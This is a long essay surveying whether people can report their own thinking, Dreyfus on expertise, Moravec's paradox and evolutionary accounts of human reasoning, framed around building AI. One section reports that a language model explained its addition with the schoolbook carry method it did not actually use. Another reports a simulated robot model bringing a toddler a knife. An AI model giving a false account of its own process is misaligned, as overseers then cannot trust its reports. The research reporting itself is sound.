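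Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own responses by working out what would plausibly cause them, using theories they share with others in their culture. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. This would make sense if reasoning evolved partly for arguing with other people, as some psychologists think, since a plausible reason can persuade whether or not it was the real one. Because people rely on the same theories, a description of thinking can seem obviously right to everyone and still be wrong.

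The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. People who gave a reason other than the cue may have been correct. If a cue raises an answer's frequency from 10% to 20%, about half of the people who gave that answer would have given it anyway, perhaps because their mothers used Tide. Critics reanalysed the job-applicant study with a different statistical test and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

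*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, that the stocking study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. A shopper might correctly remember looking at the pairs from left to right and choosing the last one, without knowing that the order made any difference. This matters to a designer who wants to copy the steps of thought, because people could be right about the steps even when they are wrong about the causes.

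### When reports are reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon, the same Simon who worked with Newell, replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of when people's reports should be accurate. They propose that people can reliably report only what they have been paying attention to. That information is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items and can lose them in seconds. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head must remember 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can mention it, but someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer from long-term memory and has no steps to report.

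The theory has definite implications for how to question people:

- They should say what they are thinking while they work, without explaining or justifying it.
- If the questions have to come afterwards, they should come immediately and concern one particular problem, not how the person generally solves such problems.
- The questions should not suggest an answer. People may say yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering any subgoal.
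- Nobody should expect reports on how people recognise things, or on skills so practised that they have become automatic.

Most of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review broke at least one of these conditions. In one, an experimenter told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why. They could not have answered from memory, because they had never been thinking about how they compared with other people. Under better conditions, reports and behaviour can agree very closely. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people stated a rule for sorting cards and then sorted them. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

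The two sides also disagreed about a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to one cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it while holding the other. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps reported the hint, and that those who didn't report it said the idea had come all at once, as happens when people recognize something. This explains well why people forgot the hint, but it explains another of Maier's results less well. Before giving the real hint, he gave some people a useless one by twirling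 a weight on a cord, and all of them said that the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

Asking people to think aloud might change how they think. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people did, though it tended to slow them down. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking, however, improved their performance. This suggests that an explanation is partly new thinking, so a designer who copies it may be copying something the person would not otherwise have done. Even though thinking aloud barely affects performance, the words may still leave out something important. This is harder to check, because nobody has a complete independent record of someone's thoughts to compare them with.

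*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people know how they decide. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to each attribute, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The 147 decision scientists whom the researchers asked to predict the figure for homes guessed 0.44 on average.

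Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison that had been damaging in the job-applicant study. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices, so the choosers were not relying only on shared theories or on watching their own choices. However, the researchers had told the choosers at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and Nisbett and Wilson had left open that people might do better under such conditions.

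People were much better at reporting what mattered to them than at reporting how they turned it into a choice. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, such as weighing everything or looking at just one attribute, when guessing would have given about 17%. This is disappointing for someone who wants to build a machine, because the program would need the method as well as a list of what tenants care about.

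Together, these studies support Ericsson and Simon on slow, unfamiliar problems that people solve in steps, the same problems on which the General Problem Solver did best. They give a designer much less help with perception, recognition and practised skill, on which a large part of expertise depends.

### Dreyfus on experts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought even perfect questioning would not extract an expert's rules, because experts don't use any. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver follows simple rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also notices things that are hard to define, like the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. A proficient driver immediately sees what matters but still has to decide what to do, while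 an expert usually sees what to do immediately too.

The brothers supported this account with a story about US Air Force instructors, who taught student pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order and believed that they did so themselves. When psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes, they found that the instructors weren't following the rule. The brothers also had the chess master Julio Kaplan play very fast games while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which they took to show that his skill didn't depend on conscious analysis. A test of one player is weak evidence, and fast chess is the kind that leaves the least time for analysis.

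Dreyfus also argued on philosophical grounds that rules don't specify every circumstance in which they apply, so following one takes judgment. If that judgment consisted of further rules, they would need judgment as well, and so on. He concluded that intelligent behaviour must rest on something other than rules. The usual reply is that the regress stops at a mechanism. Soar, for example, doesn't need a rule for matching another rule's conditions against working memory, because its architecture does the matching.

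Builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, called this work a bottleneck. He described how a specialist would state a rule, then look at a case where it failed and explain that experience teaches the exceptions. In his account, the knowledge threatened to become thousands of special cases. Some researchers spoke of a paradox of expertise, in which the people who knew most were often the least able to explain what they did.

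An experiment by Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky (1980) suggests how much the interviews could miss. They wrote one set of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases based on what a plant pathologist told them, and a learning program derived another from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new cases, the expert's stated rules put the right disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules did so over 97% of the time. This result counts against asking experts for rules, but also against Dreyfus, because rules could do the job well even though the expert had not been able to supply them.

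Simon replied to Dreyfus that intuition is recognition. A chess master has learned tens of thousands of patterns, and a familiar one brings a good move to mind without conscious search. To account for why such knowledge is hard to report, Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a computer program that a compiler has translated into a faster form. The skill's intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person can't describe them. The Dreyfus brothers replied that nobody had shown that an expert still had the novice's rules in any form.

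Interviews can't settle whether experts use compiled rules or no rules, because experts couldn't report any rules in either case. The answer therefore makes little difference to an attempt to copy experts by asking them how they think.

### What Dreyfus got wrong

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, accused Dreyfus in 1968 of confusing what programs had not yet done with what they could never do. For example, Dreyfus had emphasized in 1965 how badly computers played chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied, fairly, that he had been describing the programs of the time.

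Dreyfus's more serious mistake about chess was to think that a program wouldn't get far by counting through possible moves, because strong players focus on the promising ones. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining roughly 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how Kasparov played, but Deep Blue didn't have to play the same way to win.

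In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he also argued that digital computers could not understand everyday language or recognise varied or distorted patterns. Neural networks now do both without anyone writing down the rules, so his criticism of the rule-writers has held up better than his conclusion about machines. By 1992 he was arguing that a network would need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to generalise as people do. Language models have learned a great deal of common sense without such a body. He could still be right that they don't generalise exactly as people do, but that would be a point about human-like rather than human-level AI.

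In each case, Dreyfus correctly saw that people's explicit descriptions left something out. He then assumed that a machine would need the missing part in its human form.

### How self-observation may skew AI research

Researchers may try to build the parts of their own minds that they notice most easily. The AI researcher Cameron Berg has argued that this happened. He points out that people talk easily about what they see but struggle to name common smells, and that academic literature searches for AI and vision return about a hundred times as many results as those for AI and smell. He doubts that vision is a hundred times as important to the mind. He thinks researchers have also neglected social skills and practised abilities like riding a bicycle, which people struggle to describe and can perform worse after trying to describe.

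Berg traces all this to a division between descriptive cognition, which builds models of the world, and normative cognition, which decides what is worth doing. He argues that a mind's descriptive part cannot model its normative part, and that AI researchers have therefore concentrated on prediction and neglected values.

The general idea is plausible, but the evidence for this version of it is weak. Researchers have good reasons to prefer vision apart from introspection, since cameras are cheap and pictures are plentiful. Reinforcement learning, which is about choosing actions for their value, has been a major part of AI for decades. Morris and colleagues found that people could report quite accurately how much weight they gave to different attributes, even though weighing what one cares about is a clear case of what Berg calls normative cognition.

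An experimental psychologist who commented on Berg's essay objected that the early history of AI went the other way. Researchers such as McCarthy began with explicit reasoning, represented it in logic, and turned to learning only after that approach had failed badly. On this view, researchers now emphasize learning and pattern recognition because of that failure, not because of a blind spot in their minds. The commenter and Berg disagree less than it seems, because one uses "normative" to mean reasoning and the other uses it to mean valuing. The objection also supports the broader claim that self-observation misleads designers, since explicit reasoning is the part of thinking that people notice most.

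Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about the senses, saying that the first AI researchers assumed general intelligence didn't need them. But he also warns against treating the failure of the researchers' programs as proof that intelligence does need senses, since the programs also lacked legs and their failure doesn't show that intelligence requires walking.

### A language model explains its arithmetic

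Researchers can look inside a neural network in a way that they can't yet look inside a person, so they can compare an explanation with the process it is supposed to describe. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59, and found two main routes running in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95.

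When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method.

They also checked that the table affected the model's output. The same internal component was active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where the correct year was 1995. When they replaced that component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

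The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying, so repeating one is a good way to predict what comes next after someone asks how a sum works. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's account of the job-applicant study, in which people gave explanations they had learned from their culture. The example shows that a system can get the right answer and give a clear, conventional and false account of how it did so. For both people and AI systems, a correct answer with a sensible explanation is not enough to show that the explanation is true.

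This result doesn't show that people's accounts are usually false. It comes from one sum in one model, now an old one, which had to answer in a single word and so wrote down no intermediate steps to consult later. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, the model was more like a person adding 3 and 4 than a person multiplying 17 by 45. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper does write a 5 and carry a 1, because a teacher showed them how. People can accurately describe methods that they learned from explicit instructions and carry out step by step, and a programmer can copy those descriptions, but few human abilities come with such instructions.

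## The charge of human exceptionalism

Arithmetic on paper is a good candidate for copying because people can describe exactly how they do it. Some critics of the top-down approach would object even if people could describe all their reasoning that well. They think reasoning is a small and recent part of intelligence, so a perfect description of it would leave out most of what a designer needs.

No critic sets out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec and from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, it goes like this:

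1. The reasoning that sets humans apart is a late, thin addition to abilities they share with other animals.
2. Perception and action took far longer to evolve than reasoning did.
3. Abilities that took longer to evolve are harder for engineers to build.
4. Researchers concentrate on reasoning because they prize it and notice it in themselves, not because it makes up most of intelligence.
5. So a designer who models a machine on human reasoning is aiming at the wrong target.

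### Brooks, Moravec and a squirrel

The dates come from *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990). The last column here gives them as shares of the time since the first cells appeared.

| Event | Years ago, according to Brooks | Share of the time since the first cells |
|---|---|---|
| First single cells | 3.5 billion | 100% |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 16% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 7% |
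| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 0.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 0.07% |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | 0.0005% |
| Writing | Under 5,000 | About 0.0001% |

Brooks concluded that reason, language and expert knowledge are "rather simple" once an animal has "the essence of being and reacting", by which he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

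Brooks tried to build that part first. His robot Herbert wandered around offices taking empty soda cans from desks, and it had no central program keeping track of what it was doing. When a laser scanner detected something shaped like a can, the robot moved until its arm was lined up. The arm received no signal that a can was there. It had its own program, which started it moving when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. So if a person put a can in Herbert's hand, Herbert took it, although nobody had planned for that. When people objected that such robots couldn't do some harder task, Brooks replied that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess.

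In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Rodney Brooks also described how researchers had come to approach intelligence by starting with thought and reason, which he said people know about only through introspection.

Moravec had made a similar case in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes at length in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge about perceiving and moving supports it. He believed that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people haven't yet mastered it. He also observed that making a computer match an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers was fairly easy, but giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible.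 This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

Sutton makes the charge most bluntly in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had brought up an anthropologist's work on what distinguishes humans. Sutton asked why he was trying to distinguish humans at all, since humans are animals and what they share with other animals is more interesting. Patel answered that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, so anyone trying to replicate intelligence should want to know why humans can. Sutton said he considered the opposite obvious. He thought researchers who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there", and that language was "a small veneer on the surface".

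Patel then gave a good example in support of Sutton's view. All mammals keep learning throughout their lives. AI systems didn't, though they could solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can.

### Three things "exceptional" could mean

Sutton and Patel agree that humans differ from other animals, and Sutton grants that learning from one's elders may be part of the difference. They disagree about whether the difference is what matters for building intelligence. Neither discusses whether humans rank higher than squirrels, though the word "exceptionalism" suggests such a ranking.

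These claims are easy to confuse. Humans are the only primates with chins, but a machine doesn't need a chin, so a trait can be unique to humans and still be irrelevant to AI. Shared traits can be irrelevant too, such as the kidneys that people and squirrels both have. A zoologist can study how bats find their way in the dark without ranking bats above other animals. Likewise, Patel's argument doesn't require ranking humans above other animals. It requires only that we want machines to do things like building semiconductors, and that humans are the only known example of anything that does.

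The charge of exceptionalism gets much of its sting from the idea of rank, which makes the other side sound vain. Without the idea of rank, the two men disagree about engineering priorities, and both could be right. High-level cognition could be a small part of human intelligence and still account for most of the difference between humans and other animals. A field should turn to it once it has the basics, such as perception and movement. In 1990, when robots could barely cross a room, Brooks had good reason to think his field still lacked those basics.

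### Does slow evolution mean hard engineering?

Human reasoning certainly appeared late. It is harder to say whether it is a thin layer, because that image assumes that the animal mind stayed much the same underneath while reasoning formed on top. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning is not a separate skill that can be learned without everything below it. If so, the critics are wrong to call it a veneer, but the top-down designer's hope of building reasoning separately also fails.

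Some of Brooks's dates are wrong by current estimates (agriculture is about 12,000 years old, for example), but this hardly matters because the argument depends only on rough proportions. A bigger problem is that 84% of the time in his table had passed before there were any fish. Most of those three billion years went into the chemistry and structure of cells, so they are very little evidence of how hard it is to see or walk. If we start from the first fish instead, vertebrates have been perceiving and moving for about 550 million years, which is still 220 times as long as the 2.5 million years of humans.

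But a ratio of 220 to 1 doesn't mean that perception is 220 times as hard to build, or even that it is harder. Natural selection doesn't work towards a goal, so an ability may appear late because it is difficult, because it depends on other abilities, or because it wouldn't have helped any earlier animal to have more offspring. The same dates can also support the opposite conclusion. Mammals had been around for almost 250 million years before one line of them started doing science, so perhaps that last step was very hard.

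Engineers also use different materials than living things do, and they can plan. By Brooks's dates, photosynthetic plants appeared a billion years after the first cells. People made a practical solar cell a little over a century after discovering that light can produce an electric current. Solar cells differ from leaves, but that may not matter to someone who wants power from sunlight.

Brooks knew that the dates could also suggest that symbols were the key invention, since things moved quickly once they had appeared, and that AI researchers could perhaps start with them. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was fair evidence about getting around a building but weak evidence about reasoning, which his robots didn't do. He admitted that both camps had only vague hopes that their methods would extend to harder problems.

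Brooks's 1991 paper contains better evidence that perception was hard for engineers, and this evidence doesn't depend on evolution. Three early mobile robots, including Shakey, which was built in California in the late 1960s, made a model of their surroundings, planned a route through the model and then moved. Researchers had prepared the rooms for them, and almost nothing in the rooms changed. Even so, Brooks reports that the robots were very slow and that most of their computing time went into perceiving and building the model, with relatively little going into planning.

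### Moravec's paradox in late 2026

People now often quote Moravec's paradox as the claim that tasks that are hard for humans are easy for computers, and vice versa. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes this looser form from what Moravec probably meant. As a general rule, the looser form is false. Narayanan points out that tic-tac-toe is easy for both humans and computers, and predicting stock prices or hit songs is hard for both. He argues that AI researchers pay little attention to such tasks because the easy ones are boring and nobody makes progress on the hard ones. If researchers consider only the remaining tasks, those that are easy for people will seem hard for machines, and vice versa, whether or not this is true in general.

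In January 2026, Narayanan said that nobody had tested the paradox. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published that November, came close to testing it. The study gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting.

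The researchers had also tested 315 candidate questions on people. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, and most accurate on vision, at 84%. The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

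This seems to support Moravec strongly, but the way the researchers chose their questions may have contributed to the result. They used only questions that some model had got wrong. A logic question may have to be so intricate to defeat a model that people get it wrong too, whereas a photograph of overlapping keys is enough for a vision question. That difference could explain some of the reversal. Kelly and colleagues warn that only the order of the categories is comparable between people and models, not the scores.

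The gap is also closing. Under the paper's strict measure, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers four versions of it correctly, four times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.5% on the mathematical questions and 73.9% on vision. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98.3% and 90.2%. Vision was no longer a special weakness for the best model on this test, since its vision score was slightly above its 88.9% on reasoning and language.

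One of the paper's findings does favour Brooks. Reducing how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering lowered its strict score by 42 percentage points on the mathematical questions but only 3 on vision. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much if the model hasn't seen the picture correctly.

Two other tests from autumn 2026 found trouble with vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed 461 of 2,876 visual items, about 16%, on each of three attempts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks by cause. Perception accounted for 53%, inferring something the picture didn't directly show for 41%, and abstract reasoning for 5%. Visual tests naturally turn up visual errors, but 5% is still a very small share.

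In the same year, researchers used AI to prove open conjectures in mathematics. Moravec would have led us to expect roughly this, that AI systems could help prove conjectures and still miscount mugs.

Robots, his other example, are improving fast from a low base. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's new model for controlling them on 10 November. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), humanoid robots at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany used this model and a second one that kept track of the work to pick metal brackets out of bins and sort them in the order the production line needed. They succeeded 96% of the time. That is one task in a factory, though, and Google didn't disclose the number of trials or how fast the robots worked.

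Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in new rooms and lighting. A one-year-old can't do most such work, so this test sets a higher standard for machines than Moravec's comparison did.

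An index run by the robot-evaluation firm Playground suggests that robots are improving quickly. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, on five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and some of the remaining failures are alarming. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that Claude models behaved well in nearly all written scenarios but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations designed to provoke failures.

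Moravec's observation still describes many of AI's weaknesses, but it has been less accurate as a forecast, because machines haven't acquired abilities in the order he would have predicted. Narayanan notes that object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old and research mathematics a few thousand at most, yet machines became good at recognising objects more than a decade before they could prove major conjectures. The reasoning that was easy for machines in Moravec's day was planning how to stack blocks.

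Narayanan suggests that a machine's success at a task may depend on whether it can get fast, accurate feedback. A chess program gets the result as soon as a game ends, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments. In January he doubted that AI could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research, and that doubt is now out of date for mathematics. His explanation has held up better, since a computer can check a proof, whereas practice with a real robot is slow and expensive. It accounts for much of the pattern without appealing to evolution.

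### Why researchers chose reasoning

Brooks later wrote that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Both remarks are plausible, and the evidence on people's reports of their own thinking supports Minsky's.

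But having a motive for a belief doesn't make it false. If researchers would have thought reasoning central whether it was or not, their agreement is only weak evidence, and we need other evidence. The same suspicion applies to the critics. Brooks built mobile robots and Sutton has spent his career on learning by trial and error, and each thinks intelligence consists mostly of what he works on.

Vanity wasn't the only reason researchers focused on high-level cognition. Brooks's history of the field describes a 1948 report in which Turing considered building a machine with cameras, microphones and loudspeakers. Turing thought that learning languages would probably depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. He recommended games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world. He had considered the rest of the mind and put it off for practical reasons.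 Brooks also argues that the computers available to researchers shaped their models of thought.

### The step the argument leaves out

Even if reasoning is easy to build and perception is hard, it doesn't follow that researchers should leave reasoning alone, because an easy, useful part is often a sensible place to start. To conclude that reasoning is "the wrong target", the critics must also show that it won't work properly until the older abilities are in place.

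Moravec asserts that reasoning is effective only because sensorimotor knowledge supports it. Brooks argues for this view by saying that symbols will not match a robot's sensors and motors unless somebody builds the connection carefully, which is close to Harnad's objection. Cyc's trouble with common sense also fits this view. The AI proofs count against it, because the systems that produced them had no physical experience of the world, though they had learned a great deal from the writing of people who did.

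Human-level AI has to do the full range of intellectual work, which includes reading charts and photographs but not carrying trays, so failures in visual perception are a serious gap, more serious than clumsy hands. The critics have shown that a description of deliberate reasoning leaves out much of what intellectual work requires. Being incomplete is a milder fault than aiming at the wrong thing, and it would matter most to someone who thought reasoning was all a machine needed.

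### The same accusation against people who doubt machines

In the *Nature* commentary that calls leading language models generally intelligent, Chen and three colleagues accuse a different group, critics of that idea, of "anthropocentric bias". According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they reject the view that intelligence requires a body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it answered questions by radio and never moved.

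The philosophers Will Conner and Daniel Story replied in the comments. Conner objected that hardly anyone thinks intelligence requires a human body, since many people who think it requires a body also call molluscs intelligent. In their view, an intelligent system must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt. Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues had defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Since this definition made humans the standard, Chen and colleagues had little reason to object when critics listed human tasks that involve movement.

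Tim Maudlin replied by imagining a gigantic table that lists a good answer to every possible typed question. The table would pass any test of conversation, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. So how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and using that evidence isn't bias. This seems right if the question is whether a machine really thinks. It matters less to someone who only wants the work done, because the table would be good enough for them.

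This dispute is about how to judge existing machines, whereas Brooks and Sutton make a claim about what to build. A person can accept either accusation without the other. Sutton, for example, thinks AI researchers care too much about what is special in humans, but he also thinks language models aren't intelligent because they have no real goals. Someone else might think that copying human reasoning is the best way to build AI, but that we should judge the resulting machine by its behaviour alone.

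### Is human intelligence worth copying?

In a 2022 debate about GPT-3, an early large language model, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked why anyone would want to emulate human intelligence in a machine, any more than a mechanical engineer would want to duplicate the human body with all its fragility. Natural selection gave people many goals, such as comfort, status and the welfare of those they love, and these often conflict. A designer who wants a good translator or a safe self-driving car has no use for most of these goals.

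His argument also applies to squirrels. A squirrel's mind serves a squirrel's goals, and an engineer has no more reason to want those than a human's. Brooks, who took much inspiration from animals, partly agreed. He warned that evolution had patched brains together from whatever had worked before. He thought they probably contain leftover structures, as digestive systems do, and that copying these might be a distraction.

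Pinker went further and called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many kinds of it as there are goals and environments. He therefore expected better and better gadgets, each good at its own job, and saw no reason to care whether the best driving system was also a good babysitter. The evidence so far is against him on this point. In Playground's index, general-purpose language models now hold the top two places in controlling robots, ahead of every system designed specifically for that task. A machine can evidently be general without having human goals or bodily needs.

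## The reply from human evolution

Patel's remark that no other animal can go to the moon is not yet a case for copying high-level cognition. It becomes one with three more steps:

1. Only humans do open-ended science and technology, in which solving one problem keeps leading to new ones.
2. A human-level AI has to be able to do this too.
3. Humans can do it because of an identifiable mechanism of high-level thought that other animals lack.
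4. So a designer should model that mechanism.

The first premise is well supported for animals. Chimpanzees and crows make tools, but nothing like a semiconductor. The second follows almost directly from the meaning of "human-level AI". The third is much harder to defend, because scientists disagree about what makes humans different, and their main accounts suggest copying very different things.

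### Many specialised mechanisms

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby helped found evolutionary psychology on the idea that the mind consists largely of evolved modules. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they suggest that people have separate mental circuits for friendship, incest avoidance, status, number, landscape preference and hundreds of other things.

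They argue that a purely general learner would face too many possibilities. Suppose an animal can do 20 things at any moment and needs a plan of ten steps. There are 20¹⁰ such plans, about ten trillion, and trying them all at one per second would take more than 300,000 years. A learner that knows nothing about its problem in advance has no reason to try one plan before another. It may not recognise success either, because success in natural selection means leaving descendants, which happens too late to learn from. For example, male mice often kill pups that aren't theirs. Mating starts a timer in the male's nervous system that stops him killing pups several days before any of his own could be born, and he could hardly learn this by trial and error.

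The argument shows that a successful learner needs some inductive bias, but not that the bias has to come as hundreds of modules. The General Problem Solver avoided trying every sequence of rules by looking at how its current state differed from the goal. A neural network avoids trying every setting of its connections by making many small changes that tend to reduce its errors. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, also used the record of AI as evidence. They argued that if general methods were enough, fast computers running them should have become intelligent, and they hadn't. This argument was reasonable in 2010, but networks trained by general methods now help to prove conjectures.

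Modules are also a poor explanation of why humans stand out. Other animals have modules too, and humans can't have evolved one for making semiconductors, because none of our ancestors made them. Cosmides and Tooby recognise this problem. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which copes with new ones, and they call the evolution of improvisational intelligence a profound puzzle. They suggest it might come from combining many modules with extra machinery that controls how temporary or local information passes between them.

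### Four cards and a tattoo

The best-known evidence for an evolved module of reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 2 and 5. People have to say which cards they would turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Only an A without a 2 would break the rule, so the answer is A and 5. Most people choose A and 2, or just A.

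People solve the puzzle much more often when the rule is a bargain. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, gave Harvard students unfamiliar rules, such as one that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one version of the story, cassava was a privilege that men earned by having the tattoo, so eating it without one was cheating. In the other, the rule only described who ate what, perhaps because tattooed men lived where cassava was easy to get. In her first experiment, 75% of the students solved the puzzle when the rule was a bargain, 21% when it was a description, and 25% when it was abstract.

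Cosmides also swapped the two halves of such rules, giving, for example, "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Testing this rule requires checking the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava. People still tended to choose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, which is good evidence that the bargain had not simply made them more logical. Cosmides concluded that natural selection had given people a mechanism for detecting cheats, because cooperation can't last if people go on helping those who never repay them.

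The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed instead that people learn a general way of handling rules about permission. Cosmides and colleagues tested this with a made-up tribal law about wearing a piece of red rock around the ankle. When the law applied to people going out at night, 80% of students found the possible lawbreakers, compared with 52% when it applied to people staying at home and 44% when it applied to people taking out the garbage. All three are permission rules, but students regard only going out as a treat. In another experiment, students imagined checking the work of volunteers who assigned children to schools, where a good school admitted only children from its own town. If the volunteers were mothers handling their own children's papers, 68% of the students solved the puzzle, but only 27% did if the volunteers were absent-minded old ladies.

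The main rival explanation is that people hardly reason about the cards at all. Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, argue that people work out what the rule implies as part of understanding it, and stop as soon as they reach an implication that seems relevant enough. They then pick the cards that would test that implication. On this account, a rule without a bargain should also be easy if the story makes violations stand out. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe a prince who boasts that his country has no economic problems and that everyone of working age has a job. Readers take him to be denying that anyone is unemployed, so they check for unemployed people. In this version, 70% solved the puzzle, compared with 25% when the prince said instead that people over 65 don't have jobs.

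Sperber and Girotto also describe a way to make the card task hard even with a "must" rule. In one version, travellers to East Africa had to be immunised against cholera, and 62% of people chose the right cards to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed. When people were told that the rule was no longer in force and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15% chose those cards. Most looked for clients who had followed the rule, which seems sensible in that situation.

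Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that a specialised mechanism should override a general one whenever both apply. Relevance could then explain the answers about the prince, and cheat detection the answers about cassava. That may be right, but it makes the card task a weak test. A story about mothers who might bend the rules for their children suggests cheating and also makes violations more relevant, so both theories fit the result. Sperber and Girotto conclude that the task has never really tested Cosmides's hypothesis. Evidence from brain damage may be more useful. Cosmides and colleagues cite findings that such damage can impair reasoning about exchanges while sparing very similar reasoning about safety precautions, which we would not expect from relevance alone.

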